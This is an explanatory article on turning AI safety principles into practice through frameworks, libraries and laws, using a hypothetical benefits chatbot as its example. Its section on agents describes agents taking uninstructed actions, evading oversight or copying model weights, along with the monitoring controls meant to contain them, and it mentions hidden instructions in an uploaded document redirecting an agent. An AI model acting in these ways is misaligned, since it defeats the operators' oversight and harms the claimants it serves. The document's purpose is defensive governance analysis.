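# Open-source code libraries and reference frameworks for applying AI safety principles in practice

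## Why safety principles need tools, and what the tools are

AI safety principles are short public statements that artificial intelligence systems should be safe, fair, transparent and accountable. Governments, companies and research groups have published dozens of sets of them, most since 2016. An engineer building or buying a system cannot work directly from such a statement, because it doesn't include a method. Two kinds of shared resource supply methods. Reference frameworks are published documents that set out the tasks, roles and records an organisation needs to act on the principles. Open-source code libraries are software that anyone can freely read, use and change. Developers call them from their own programs to test an AI system or filter its inputs and outputs.

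Under a reference framework, a hospital might have to test its triage software for dangerous advice and name the person who signs off on the results. A code library runs the test and counts the failures. Neither specifies how many failures the hospital should tolerate.

### One principle and what it leaves open

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted five AI principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019 and last revised them in May 2024. Under Principle 1.4, an AI system should be "robust, secure and safe" from its design to its retirement. It should work properly and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision added that people should be able, "as appropriate", to override,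 repair or retire a system that risks causing "undue harm".

Hardly anyone would object to this. A company that takes it seriously still has four things to settle before it can act.

Applying a safety principle requires deciding which harms count. The Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "harm", "safe" or "unreasonable". The neighbouring principle on accountability lists risks only under broad headings: harmful bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), and labour and intellectual property rights. People can still disagree about whether a wrong answer about a deadline that costs somebody a month's rent is a safety failure or merely a mistake.

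Principle 1.4 also doesn't specify a test, unit or sample size. The OECD's commentary page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, explains robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, which narrows the meaning but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is reasonable, so the company also needs a limit on how much risk to accept. The same commentary cites existing law, such as consumer protection law, as a source for defining unreasonable safety risks. It leaves governments to work out, with stakeholders, how far those laws apply to AI.

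The principles also leave open who decides. Under the accountability principle, every "AI actor", meaning anyone actively involved in building, deploying or operating a system, should manage risks according to its role, the context and its ability to act. The developer of a model, the firm that builds a product on it and the agency that runs the product can each read this as mainly someone else's job. A court can't settle the matter from the text either, because an OECD Recommendation is a political commitment and, unlike an OECD Decision, is not legally binding.

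There are decent reasons for the vagueness. The OECD wanted a text flexible enough to last, and no single failure rate could suit both a film recommender and an insulin pump. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) notes that forty-two countries agreed to the principles in 2019. They probably would not all have signed a list of numerical limits.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, accepts that loose wording lets people fit a principle to its context, but argues that broad agreement on a principle does not extend to the requirements derived from it. Putting a principle into practice means turning it into a more specific norm, and then turning that norm into a requirement that a developer can meet. Each step involves a choice of values, so each needs its own justification. For example, people who all agree that a system should be safe may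 still disagree about whether a 1% failure rate on a particular test is safe enough.

How much tools can help depends on why the gap between principles and practice exists. Mittelstadt names four things that medicine has and AI development lacks: common aims with a duty to the patient, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Tools can supply methods, but not a duty to the public or a penalty for neglect. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) makes the related point that organisations have to change how they work as well as the techniques they use.

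Morley and colleagues were more hopeful about tools. They argued that AI ethics had focused on the "what" and neglected the "how", and cited a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources. But in *Ethics as a service* (2021), they concluded that almost all the existing tools were either so flexible that a company could claim to be ethical while changing little, or too strict to fit the case at hand. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) still describes the gap between principles and practice as persistent. This does not show that the tools fail, since the gap could also persist because few people use them.

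### Principles, frameworks, standards, libraries and laws

People in the field use these words loosely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls its *Inspect* software a "framework" in its documentation, though it is a code library in the sense used here. The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind | What it contains | Example | Usual producers |
|---|---|---|---|
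| Principle | A broad statement of what a system should be, with no method | OECD principle 1.4 | Governments, intergovernmental bodies, companies, nonprofits |
| Reference framework | Tasks, roles and records that serve the principles | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Government agencies, universities, companies, nonprofits |
| Formal standard | Requirements that a standards body adopts by a set procedure, often worded so that an auditor can check them | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI | National and international standards bodies |
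| Code library | Software that developers call from their own programs | Inspect | Companies, universities, government institutes, nonprofits |
| Law | Duties that bind, with penalties for breach | The European Union's AI Act | Legislatures |

A formal standard, like a reference framework, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, even though it sounds mandatory. The practical difference is that an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, whereas an organisation can usually say only that it "uses" or "follows" a framework.

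Code libraries for safety have two main uses, testing and filtering. A test library runs set tasks on a model or system and scores the results, usually before release. A runtime filter checks inputs, outputs or actions while people are using the system, and can block them. A filter is a control, meaning a specific measure that reduces a risk and that someone can check. A control can also be a rule for staff, such as requiring two of them to approve every change to the system.

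*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different division into technical tools (libraries, algorithms and platforms), procedural tools (checklists, assessment frameworks and templates) and educational tools such as courses. The division comes from the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public list to which anyone can submit an entry. It includes tools from producers as varied as the Australian government, the software company Salesforce and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The OECD neither vets nor endorses the entries, so a listing is not evidence that a tool works.

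### From statements to software, 2016 to 2024

Most of the principles came out within about three years. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had produced one of its own. Transparency came up in 73 of the 84, and "non-maleficence", their heading for safety, security and the avoidance of harm, came up in 60. Jobin and colleagues found large differences in what the writers meant by these shared words and in what they wanted done.

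Developers were releasing tools before the principles were finished. In October 2018, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues presented *AI Fairness 360*, an open-source toolkit from IBM. They wanted to move fairness algorithms from research into industry and give researchers a common way to share and evaluate them. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that the toolkit offers more than 71 metrics for measuring unwanted bias in a dataset or model, and nine algorithms for reducing it. Fairlearn, a similar toolkit, began at Microsoft Research and later became a community project.

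These toolkits suited systems that score people, such as loan or job applicants, because developers can compare approval rates between groups. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) found that most open-source ethics tools dealt with fairness and bias, and only a few with security, privacy or explanation. Papademas and colleagues reported that tools for robustness had become common by July 2025, but tools for digital security were still scarce. They suggest that developers first built tools for what was easiest to quantify and what regulators and the public were asking for.

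Chatbots present a different problem because their output is free text, and comparing approval rates cannot show whether a sentence would endanger the person reading it. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and treating AI risks of all kinds. On 10 May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, free software that runs tests on language models and scores the answers. In its press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the UK government promised "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world".

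### What an open-source licence permits, and why sharing might help

Published code is open source only if its licence, the legal terms under which the owner releases it, meets the ten criteria in *The Open Source Definition* (2006) from the nonprofit Open Source Initiative. The licence must let anyone share the software, change it and distribute the changed version. The source code must be available in the form a programmer would edit, and the licence may not exclude any person, group or field of work. Ministries, start-ups and universities can therefore all use a safety library released on these terms, and so can someone studying a filter in order to get round it.

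Inspect carries the MIT licence, according to the package listing for *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). Under the text in SPDX's *MIT License*, anyone may use, copy, modify, publish and sell the software as long as the copyright notice stays with it. The software comes "as is", without warranty, so an agency that relies on the library has no guarantee that the tests will catch anything. The licence covers only the library, not the model under test, which is often entirely closed.

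Advocates of sharing expect three benefits, but each is a hypothesis that could be wrong for safety tools even if it holds for software in general.

One hypothesis is that open-source tools lower costs because nobody has to rewrite a library that already exists. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, as reported by The Stack. That figure covers all software, most of which has nothing to do with AI safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners praise toolkits for sparing them from building everything from scratch. However, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes duplicate tools that often do not work together, which makes development slower and more expensive. The hypothesis fails if choosing, combining and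 maintaining free tools costs as much as they save.

Another is outside inspection. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) notes that companies often build their own evaluation tools and rarely share them or let outsiders examine them. A flaw in such a tool can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. If the code is open, outsiders can find the flaw, but attackers can read the code too. François and colleagues respond by pointing to cybersecurity, where most specialists think open tools help defenders more than they help attackers, according to the US government's cybersecurity agency. Even so, being able to inspect the code helps only if someone with the time and skill does it and someone else fixes the flaws they find.

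The last benefit is comparable results. If two laboratories run the same test with the same code, a buyer or regulator should be able to compare their scores. This was the British government's main public argument for releasing Inspect. But the scores are comparable only if the laboratories also use the same questions, settings and scoring rules, and an open licence lets anyone change all of these.

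### The benefits chatbot

Suppose a national benefits agency runs a chatbot on its website and has promised the public that it will be "safe". This agency is invented, but on 29 September 2026 President Trump unveiled America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that he wants to be the first stop for federal services (New Vision, *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services*, 2026). The chatbot uses more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, eligibility, fees and deadlines, and support for forms and applications should follow from 2027 (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026).

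The invented agency rents a language model from a supplier and adds its own instructions and guidance pages. The users are people who receive or want unemployment, disability or housing payments, and relatives and advisers who write on their behalf. The chatbot explains who qualifies, lists the documents a claimant needs, gives deadlines and tells signed-in users how far a claim has got. It cannot approve, refuse or change a claim. During office hours it can pass a conversation to staff. It handles a million conversations a month.

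Many of these people write because something has gone wrong, and a few mention suicide or self-harm. The harm to prevent is an unsafe reply to one of those few people. For example, a man whose payment has stopped might write that he can't see the point of going on and ask when the next payment is due. A reply that gave only the correct date would be accurate but unsafe. A reply would also be unsafe if it described ways to self-harm, discouraged him from seeking help, or promised a call from staff that nobody would make.

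Agencies already have rules for how human staff should respond when someone talks of suicide or self-harm. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions gives its staff a six-point plan in its *Suicide or self-harm* guidance. Staff take the statement seriously, summon a colleague, ask questions to gauge the risk (where the person is, whether anyone is with them, whether they have already acted), advise on where to get help, call the emergency services if there is immediate danger, and record and review the incident. The plan also applies to written messages, and staff rehearse it with role-play at least twice a year.

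Software can do some of this. A chatbot can give a crisis number and log the conversation, but it cannot summon a colleague unless the agency has built a way to do so and has someone on duty to respond, day and night. The DWP also concedes that it cannot list every way a claimant might express the intention. A trained person can use judgement to make up for that, but a filter that looks for particular words will miss the man who only says he can't see the point.

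The agency's promise raises the same four questions as the OECD principle. The agency has already picked a harm. To measure it, someone has to write test messages, including indirect ones, and define an unsafe reply closely enough for two reviewers to agree. Setting the limit is harder. If one conversation in a thousand mentions self-harm, which makes 1,000 a month, and 1% of the replies are unsafe, ten people a month will receive an unsafe reply. The agency could add a filter that passes every suspicious conversation to staff, but if the filter wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000, staff will receive about 20,000 needless referrals a month, and the people in real danger will wait in the same queue. A more sensitive filter would reduce the unsafe replies but lengthen the queue.

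Choosing between those two outcomes is a decision about risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation has agreed to accept. The agency's director or a minister could make it, ideally with advice from clinicians. If neither does, the engineer who sets the filter's threshold makes the decision by default.

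## How risk management guides turn principles into tasks

The benefits agency has promised a safe chatbot and now has to divide the work among its staff. A risk management guide can list the tasks. The best known guide is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST published it after three workshops and two public drafts. NIST wrote it for organisations of every size, in every sector, using any kind of AI.

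### Risk as probability and severity

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but it gives no formula for combining them. The usual shortcut is to multiply the two, and the result then depends heavily on how the agency rates severity.

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong deadline in 0.5% of its million monthly conversations, or 5,000 times, and sends an unsafe reply to ten people at risk of self-harm. If the agency counts a wrong deadline as 1 point and an unsafe reply as 100, the deadlines are the larger risk, by 5,000 points to 1,000. If it counts an unsafe reply as 1,000 points, the unsafe replies are the larger risk, by 10,000 to 5,000. The guide doesn't set these weights, but it calls for the most urgent priority and the most thorough process for risks of serious injury or death, so the agency should deal with the self-harm replies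 first whatever weight it picks.

Unlike the OECD principle, the guide defines "safe". NIST borrows the definition from an international technical specification, under which a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Someone still has to define those conditions. Because money is property, a wrong deadline that costs somebody a month's rent is arguably a safety failure.

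Safety is one of seven characteristics that NIST expects of a trustworthy system. Such a system should also be valid and reliable, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. These characteristics can conflict. If an agency stores every conversation its chatbot has about suicide, it can check the replies, but it also accumulates extremely sensitive records. According to NIST, analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it.

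Several of the difficulties NIST lists in measuring AI risks apply to the agency. The model's supplier may use different risk measures from the agency's, or not disclose them. Laboratory results may not match what happens with real claimants. A system that takes over human work also needs a human baseline for comparison, so the agency would have to find out how often its own telephone staff mishandle a caller who mentions suicide. I expect few agencies have that figure.

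### Four functions and 72 subcategories

The practical part of the guide, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions. Govern covers setting an organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility. Map covers working out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking. Manage covers deciding whether to launch, treating risks and responding when something fails.

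NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern has 19 of the subcategories, Map has 18, Measure has 22 and Manage has 13. Govern applies across the other three functions. Once it is in place, most users would start with Map, but they can take the functions in any order and select only some of the subcategories. NIST says the actions are not a checklist.

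Each subcategory describes a finished state. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." To reach that state, the agency has to agree how many unsafe replies it will accept and write the number down. Map 1.5 doesn't specify who decides, but under Govern 2.3 executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so the choice should not fall to an engineer by default.

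Measure 2.6 requires much more work. Before launch, the agency should demonstrate that the chatbot is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely when asked a question beyond its knowledge limits. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied.

To "demonstrate" that the rate of unsafe replies is below a limit of 1%, with 95% confidence, the agency needs 299 randomly chosen test messages without a single unsafe reply. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. These figures hold only if the test messages resemble what claimants actually write, so Measure 2.3 calls for tests in conditions similar to those of real use. The agency would learn little from 300 direct statements of intent about how the system replies to the man who says only that he can't see the point of going on.

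Manage 2.4 covers the ability to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The agency therefore needs a way to take the chatbot offline, a named person with the authority to do so at any hour, and an alternative for claimants in the meantime.

Several less prominent subcategories would also change what the agency does. It should record the risks it cannot or will not measure (Measure 1.1), which makes it harder to present a short list of tests as complete. It should also consider alternatives that don't use AI, such as a better telephone line (Manage 2.1), and have a contingency plan in case the supplier's model fails (Govern 6.2).

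The guide partly answers the questions that the OECD principle leaves open. It assigns the decision to senior people and gives the agency a place to record its choice of harms, tests and limits, but it doesn't make those choices. NIST also warns that using the framework alone will not produce the necessary accountability, culture or incentives.

### From the general guide to a narrower one

The guide's 72 subcategories do not give an engineer a method. NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the guide, explains each subcategory and suggests actions to take and records to keep. In a presentation on the guide, NIST calls the Playbook a "more detailed how-to". Both the guide and the Playbook are voluntary, and users can choose the Playbook suggestions that suit them.

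A profile also narrows the guide, by adapting it to one sector, technology or use. The main one so far covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include "confabulation" (false content presented with confidence), leaks of personal data, help with chemical or biological weapons, and overreliance on a system or emotional entanglement with it. The agency can find its chosen harm, recommendations to carry out self-harm, under "dangerous, violent, or hateful content".

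The profile then attaches numbered actions to the subcategories of the main guide and tags each action with the risks it addresses. GV-1.3-002, for instance, is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of Govern. Under this action, an organisation sets minimum performance thresholds and reviews them when deciding whether to launch. Under GV-1.3-007, it plans how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. The agency would use GV-3.2-003 to write down which kinds of question its chatbot should refuse. Under GV-1.6-003, it would record which version of the supplier's model it is running, because its test results may no longer hold after the supplier changes the model.

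The profile's coverage is uneven. A public working group that helped NIST with it concentrated on governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before launch, and disclosing incidents. Many subcategories have no actions, and NIST refers users to the main guide and the Playbook for those.

A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note that NIST released on 7 April, proposes guidance for operators of essential systems. These operators often need deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output. They also need equipment that fails safely and loses performance gradually. Language models do not naturally behave like this, so a profile that fully reflected these requirements might rule out some uses. The profile has no tasks yet, and NIST's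 *Super intelligence* topic page, as updated on 30 September 2026, still listed only the concept note.

The most detailed adaptation of NIST's guide is for finance. The US Treasury released it in February 2026 for banks, insurers and investment firms. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* says it adapts the guide to the operations, regulation and consumer protection duties of financial services, but does not say how many requirements it contains. The widely reported figure of 230 "control objectives" comes from the public-private partnership behind the document, as quoted in Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) lists 81 objectives under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, contributed to the work of the Cyber Risk Institute, the nonprofit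 coalition of financial firms and trade associations that published the framework.

The financial version narrows NIST's framework by adding a level of more specific objectives. For example, NIST's Govern 1.1 says only that an organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements. Under the added objective GV-1.1.1, a firm identifies the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply to it, builds them into its policies and operations, and verifies its compliance as the rules change. A separate reference guide gives five sample controls for each objective, 1,150 in all, and examples of evidence that a control works.

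A firm first fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption, and the stage determines how many of the 230 objectives apply. The accounting firm Schneider Downs gives the number at each stage as 21, 126, 193 and 230. The second stage is for firms whose AI does not interact with customers or handle sensitive data, so a bank running something like the benefits chatbot would probably be in the third stage or higher, with at least 193 objectives to meet. That is a lot of work for a small credit union, although the legal news site Mondaq notes that the framework is not mandatory.

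### A certifiable standard and a code for the most capable models

The financial version lists ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, among its reference documents. This standard takes a different approach from NIST's. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements concern how an organisation runs itself. The main clauses cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation, and improvement. ISO's information security standard has the same structure, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse much of its paperwork.

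An organisation following ISO/IEC 42001 decides which activities its AI management system will cover, sets an AI policy, and defines its criteria for acceptable risk. It assesses its risks against those criteria and chooses controls to treat them. Then it compares its choices with 38 reference controls in an annex and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for including or leaving out each one. It also assesses the effects of its AI systems on people and society. It carries out internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals and has to correct any problems it finds.

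An outside auditor can certify the result because the requirements are about things an auditor can inspect, such as a policy, a signed review or a record of a corrected fault. But the certificate covers only the management system, so an auditor could confirm that the benefits agency had set criteria, assigned roles and followed its own procedures without judging whether the chatbot's replies to people in distress were any good. Measure 2.6 of the NIST guide comes closer to assessing those replies, but nobody can certify the agency against it.

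The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a much smaller audience. Independent experts drafted it to help developers meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

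The chapter contains ten commitments, most of them in the order a developer would carry them out. The developer writes a safety and security framework and identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. It analyses each risk using model tests and other evidence, then compares the results with its own criteria for accepting risk. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it or hold the model back. Before release, it sends a report on these steps to the EU's AI Office. The remaining commitments cover security, internal responsibility, documentation and serious incidents. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

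| | NIST's guide | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Any organisation that builds, provides or uses AI | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What it examines | An AI system in its setting | The organisation's management of AI | The model and its systemic risks |
| Form | 72 outcomes to select from | Required clauses and 38 reference controls | Ten commitments with detailed measures |
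| Who sets the acceptable risk | The organisation | The organisation | The developer, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office |
| Outside check | Optional | Certification audit | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and reports to the AI Office |

The benefits agency could use NIST's guide and seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The EU chapter would not suit the agency, but the supplier of its model might use it. The supplier would then have examined whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, but not necessarily how the model answers a claimant whose payment has stopped, so the agency would still have to test that itself.

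### Who should set the limit

Critics say such guides are too abstract and leave the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, to the user. NIST writes that its guide "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so an agency that tolerated a hundred unsafe replies a month could complete all 72 subcategories as fully as one that tolerated none. KPMG reports that many organisations believe they follow NIST's principles, but that gaps appear when they apply them to large language models. KPMG sells help with closing such gaps, so it has an interest in finding them, but it attributes the observation to earlier work by the Treasury.

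NIST replies that acceptable risk is "highly contextual" and depends on the application, the law, the organisation's priorities and changing social norms. I find this convincing for a general guide, as it was for the OECD principle, because no single failure rate suits every system. NIST advises users to start with the limits that their sector, profession or regulator has already set. Where there are none, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance, which raises the same difficulty as the OECD's "unreasonable" risk. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle the tolerance.

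The guide comes close to setting a general limit in one place. If a system poses unacceptable risk, for example because severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. A strict reading could require the agency to take the chatbot offline after one unsafe reply contributed to a suicide attempt, even if human staff made such mistakes more often. A looser reading leaves the agency to decide what counts as severe, so it still has no general limit to apply.

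The argument that thresholds depend on context is less persuasive for profiles, because a guide for a single sector could set them. The financial version is the best available test of whether sector guides do, and it suggests they don't. Expanding 72 subcategories into 230 objectives made the tasks more specific, but objective GV-1.1.1, for example, adds steps to Govern 1.1 without setting any limits. This was deliberate. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* describes the aim as "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements". An industry that writes its own guide has little reason to bind itself to a number, and a regulator may lack the evidence to choose one.

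A guide without thresholds can still affect how an organisation chooses them. If the agency sets its limit before testing, as action GV-1.3-002 implies, it will be harder to change the limit later to fit a disappointing result. If a named executive has to approve the limit, somebody will have to defend it. The EU code also requires the developer to explain its criteria to an outside body. NIST's guide has no equivalent, although under Manage 1.4 an organisation documents the risks that remain for users and for anyone who acquires the system. Publishing the number of unsafe replies tolerated from the benefits chatbot would be uncomfortable, and I think that discomfort would make the director consider the limit more carefully than adding more control objectives would.

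### The revision and the TEVV-Athlon

NIST had planned a formal review of the main guide by 2028 but is already revising it, according to a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023) on the institute's website. The notice cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so version 1.0 remains the one to use.

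The changes could reach the Core. Govern 3 covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, might also change. These edits would not determine who sets risk tolerance or how, but they could remove a prompt that is useful to the agency, since people who have lived on benefits may recognise a veiled cry for help that a software team would miss.

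NIST has been working on the least detailed part of the guide, how to carry out the measurements. Early in 2026 it sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which drafts practices for running automated tests on language models and agents. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a broader draft, followed on 7 August. It introduces a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The finished assessment is a set of "events" that, together with "tools", produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

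For the agency, the concept might be a safe response to a person in crisis. One event could be a series of role-played chats with crisis-line volunteers, and another a large batch of written test messages. The data would show how often the chatbot missed an indirect warning or promised a call that nobody would make. Using more than one event helps because role-play is realistic but slow, while written messages are quick to run but easy to make too obvious.

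In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) welcomes the draft as a useful change for leaders who rely on checklists. But because the draft is flexible, two agencies that each design their own assessment will get results that a minister cannot easily compare. The draft is also unsettled at a basic level, since NIST's request for comments, which closed on 6 October, asked whether it had defined testing, evaluation, verification and validation properly.

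### Agents that act outside their instructions

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. If the agency let its chatbot fill in and submit claims, the chatbot would become an agent, and a mistake could stop someone's rent from being paid, not just misinform them.

NIST published its main guide in January 2023, before AI agents were common, but some of it applies well to them. Map 3.5 covers human oversight, Measure 3.1 covers tracking unexpected risks, and Manage 2.4 covers shutting a system down, which matters even more when the system can act. However, these subcategories don't specify which permissions an engineer should give an agent or how to notice that it has gone beyond its task.

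The Generative AI Profile doesn't fill the gap. None of the 12 risks it lists is an agent taking actions nobody asked for. In 2024 NIST restricted the profile to risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. That choice was defensible at the time but quickly became outdated. The profile does include a plan for testing hacking and weapons capabilities, which helps developers more than it helps the agency.

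By October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) were giving advice on this risk. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for all AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit those that deploy such agents.

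The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on its task, or the means of human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not go that far but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

- Before it, an organisation builds technical controls and prepares its staff.
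- To detect it, the organisation monitors for unexpected activity and checks that the monitors themselves are reliable and secure.
- During it, staff collect evidence and shut the activity down.
- Before restarting the agents, they verify and strengthen the containment.
- They also coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The detail under these headings is far more concrete than anything in the main guide. An organisation should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route the traffic through a monitored gateway. It should limit communication between agents to the intended channels and look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in its security.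 An engineer can check most of this directly, for example by testing whether the agent can reach an unapproved website.

This weakens the claim that government guides are bound to be abstract. Writers can name the control when they have one kind of system and one kind of failure in mind, but they still leave the user to set the limit. Under practice 2.1, an organisation sets its own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and the three agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work.

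The definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an attacker has instructed, which matters to the benefits agency. If the agent changed a bank account number because of hidden instructions in a document a claimant had uploaded, the attack would not primarily be a control incident. Other documents deal with that threat. On 9 November, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an earlier NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity was criticised in December 2025 for lacking guidance on systems in which one AI directs the work of others.

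Among guides from outside the United States, the EU code covers highly capable agents most explicitly. It requires developers to assess four risks, including loss of control, and to consider whether a model can operate autonomously or evade human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 lists the level of automation as a source of risk in an annex, but has no controls specific to agents. Neither document specifies whether the benefits agency's agent should be able to submit a claim without a person checking it first. The agency would address that question under Map 3.5 of NIST's guide, but would have to write the answer itself.

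## How laws, regulators and buyers give voluntary guides force

NIST's guide is voluntary, so the benefits agency could ignore all 72 of its subcategories without breaking a rule. The guide gains force when someone else attaches consequences to it. Lawmakers can offer a legal defence to organisations that follow a named guide, require organisations to explain publicly how they use standards, or presume that a product meets the law if it meets an approved standard. Supervisors, auditors and customers can ask for evidence that an organisation follows the guide.

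### A defence in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, contains a defence of this kind. The Act bans a short list of intentional harms, such as deploying an AI system with intent to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. It also requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act.

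After a consumer complains, the attorney general can demand information about a system, including its known limitations, the metrics its owner uses to evaluate it and the safeguards in place after launch. If he finds a violation, he must give written notice and wait 60 days. He cannot sue if the organisation fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

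Under the defence, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, state guidelines or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework. On a close reading, an organisation that follows the guide must also have found the violation itself to use this defence.

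Not all lawyers read it that way. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats self-discovery as essential, while Greenberg Traurig lists substantial compliance with NIST's guide as a defence by itself. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, writes that companies that comply are presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the Act gives that presumption to everyone, without mentioning a framework.

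A court would also have to decide what "substantially complies" means for a document that has no pass mark and lets users choose which actions to take. Because the Act refers to the latest version, NIST can change what Texas expects by revising the profile.

The defence would be of little use for the benefits chatbot. If a Texas agency ran it and ten people a month received unsafe replies, that would be a serious failure but hardly an intentional one, so the ban on encouraging suicide probably wouldn't apply. The agency would therefore have little reason to try to qualify for the defence.

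### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's first AI law would have made a defence more valuable because it covered carelessness as well as intent. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. A company using such a system could show that care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's guide, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

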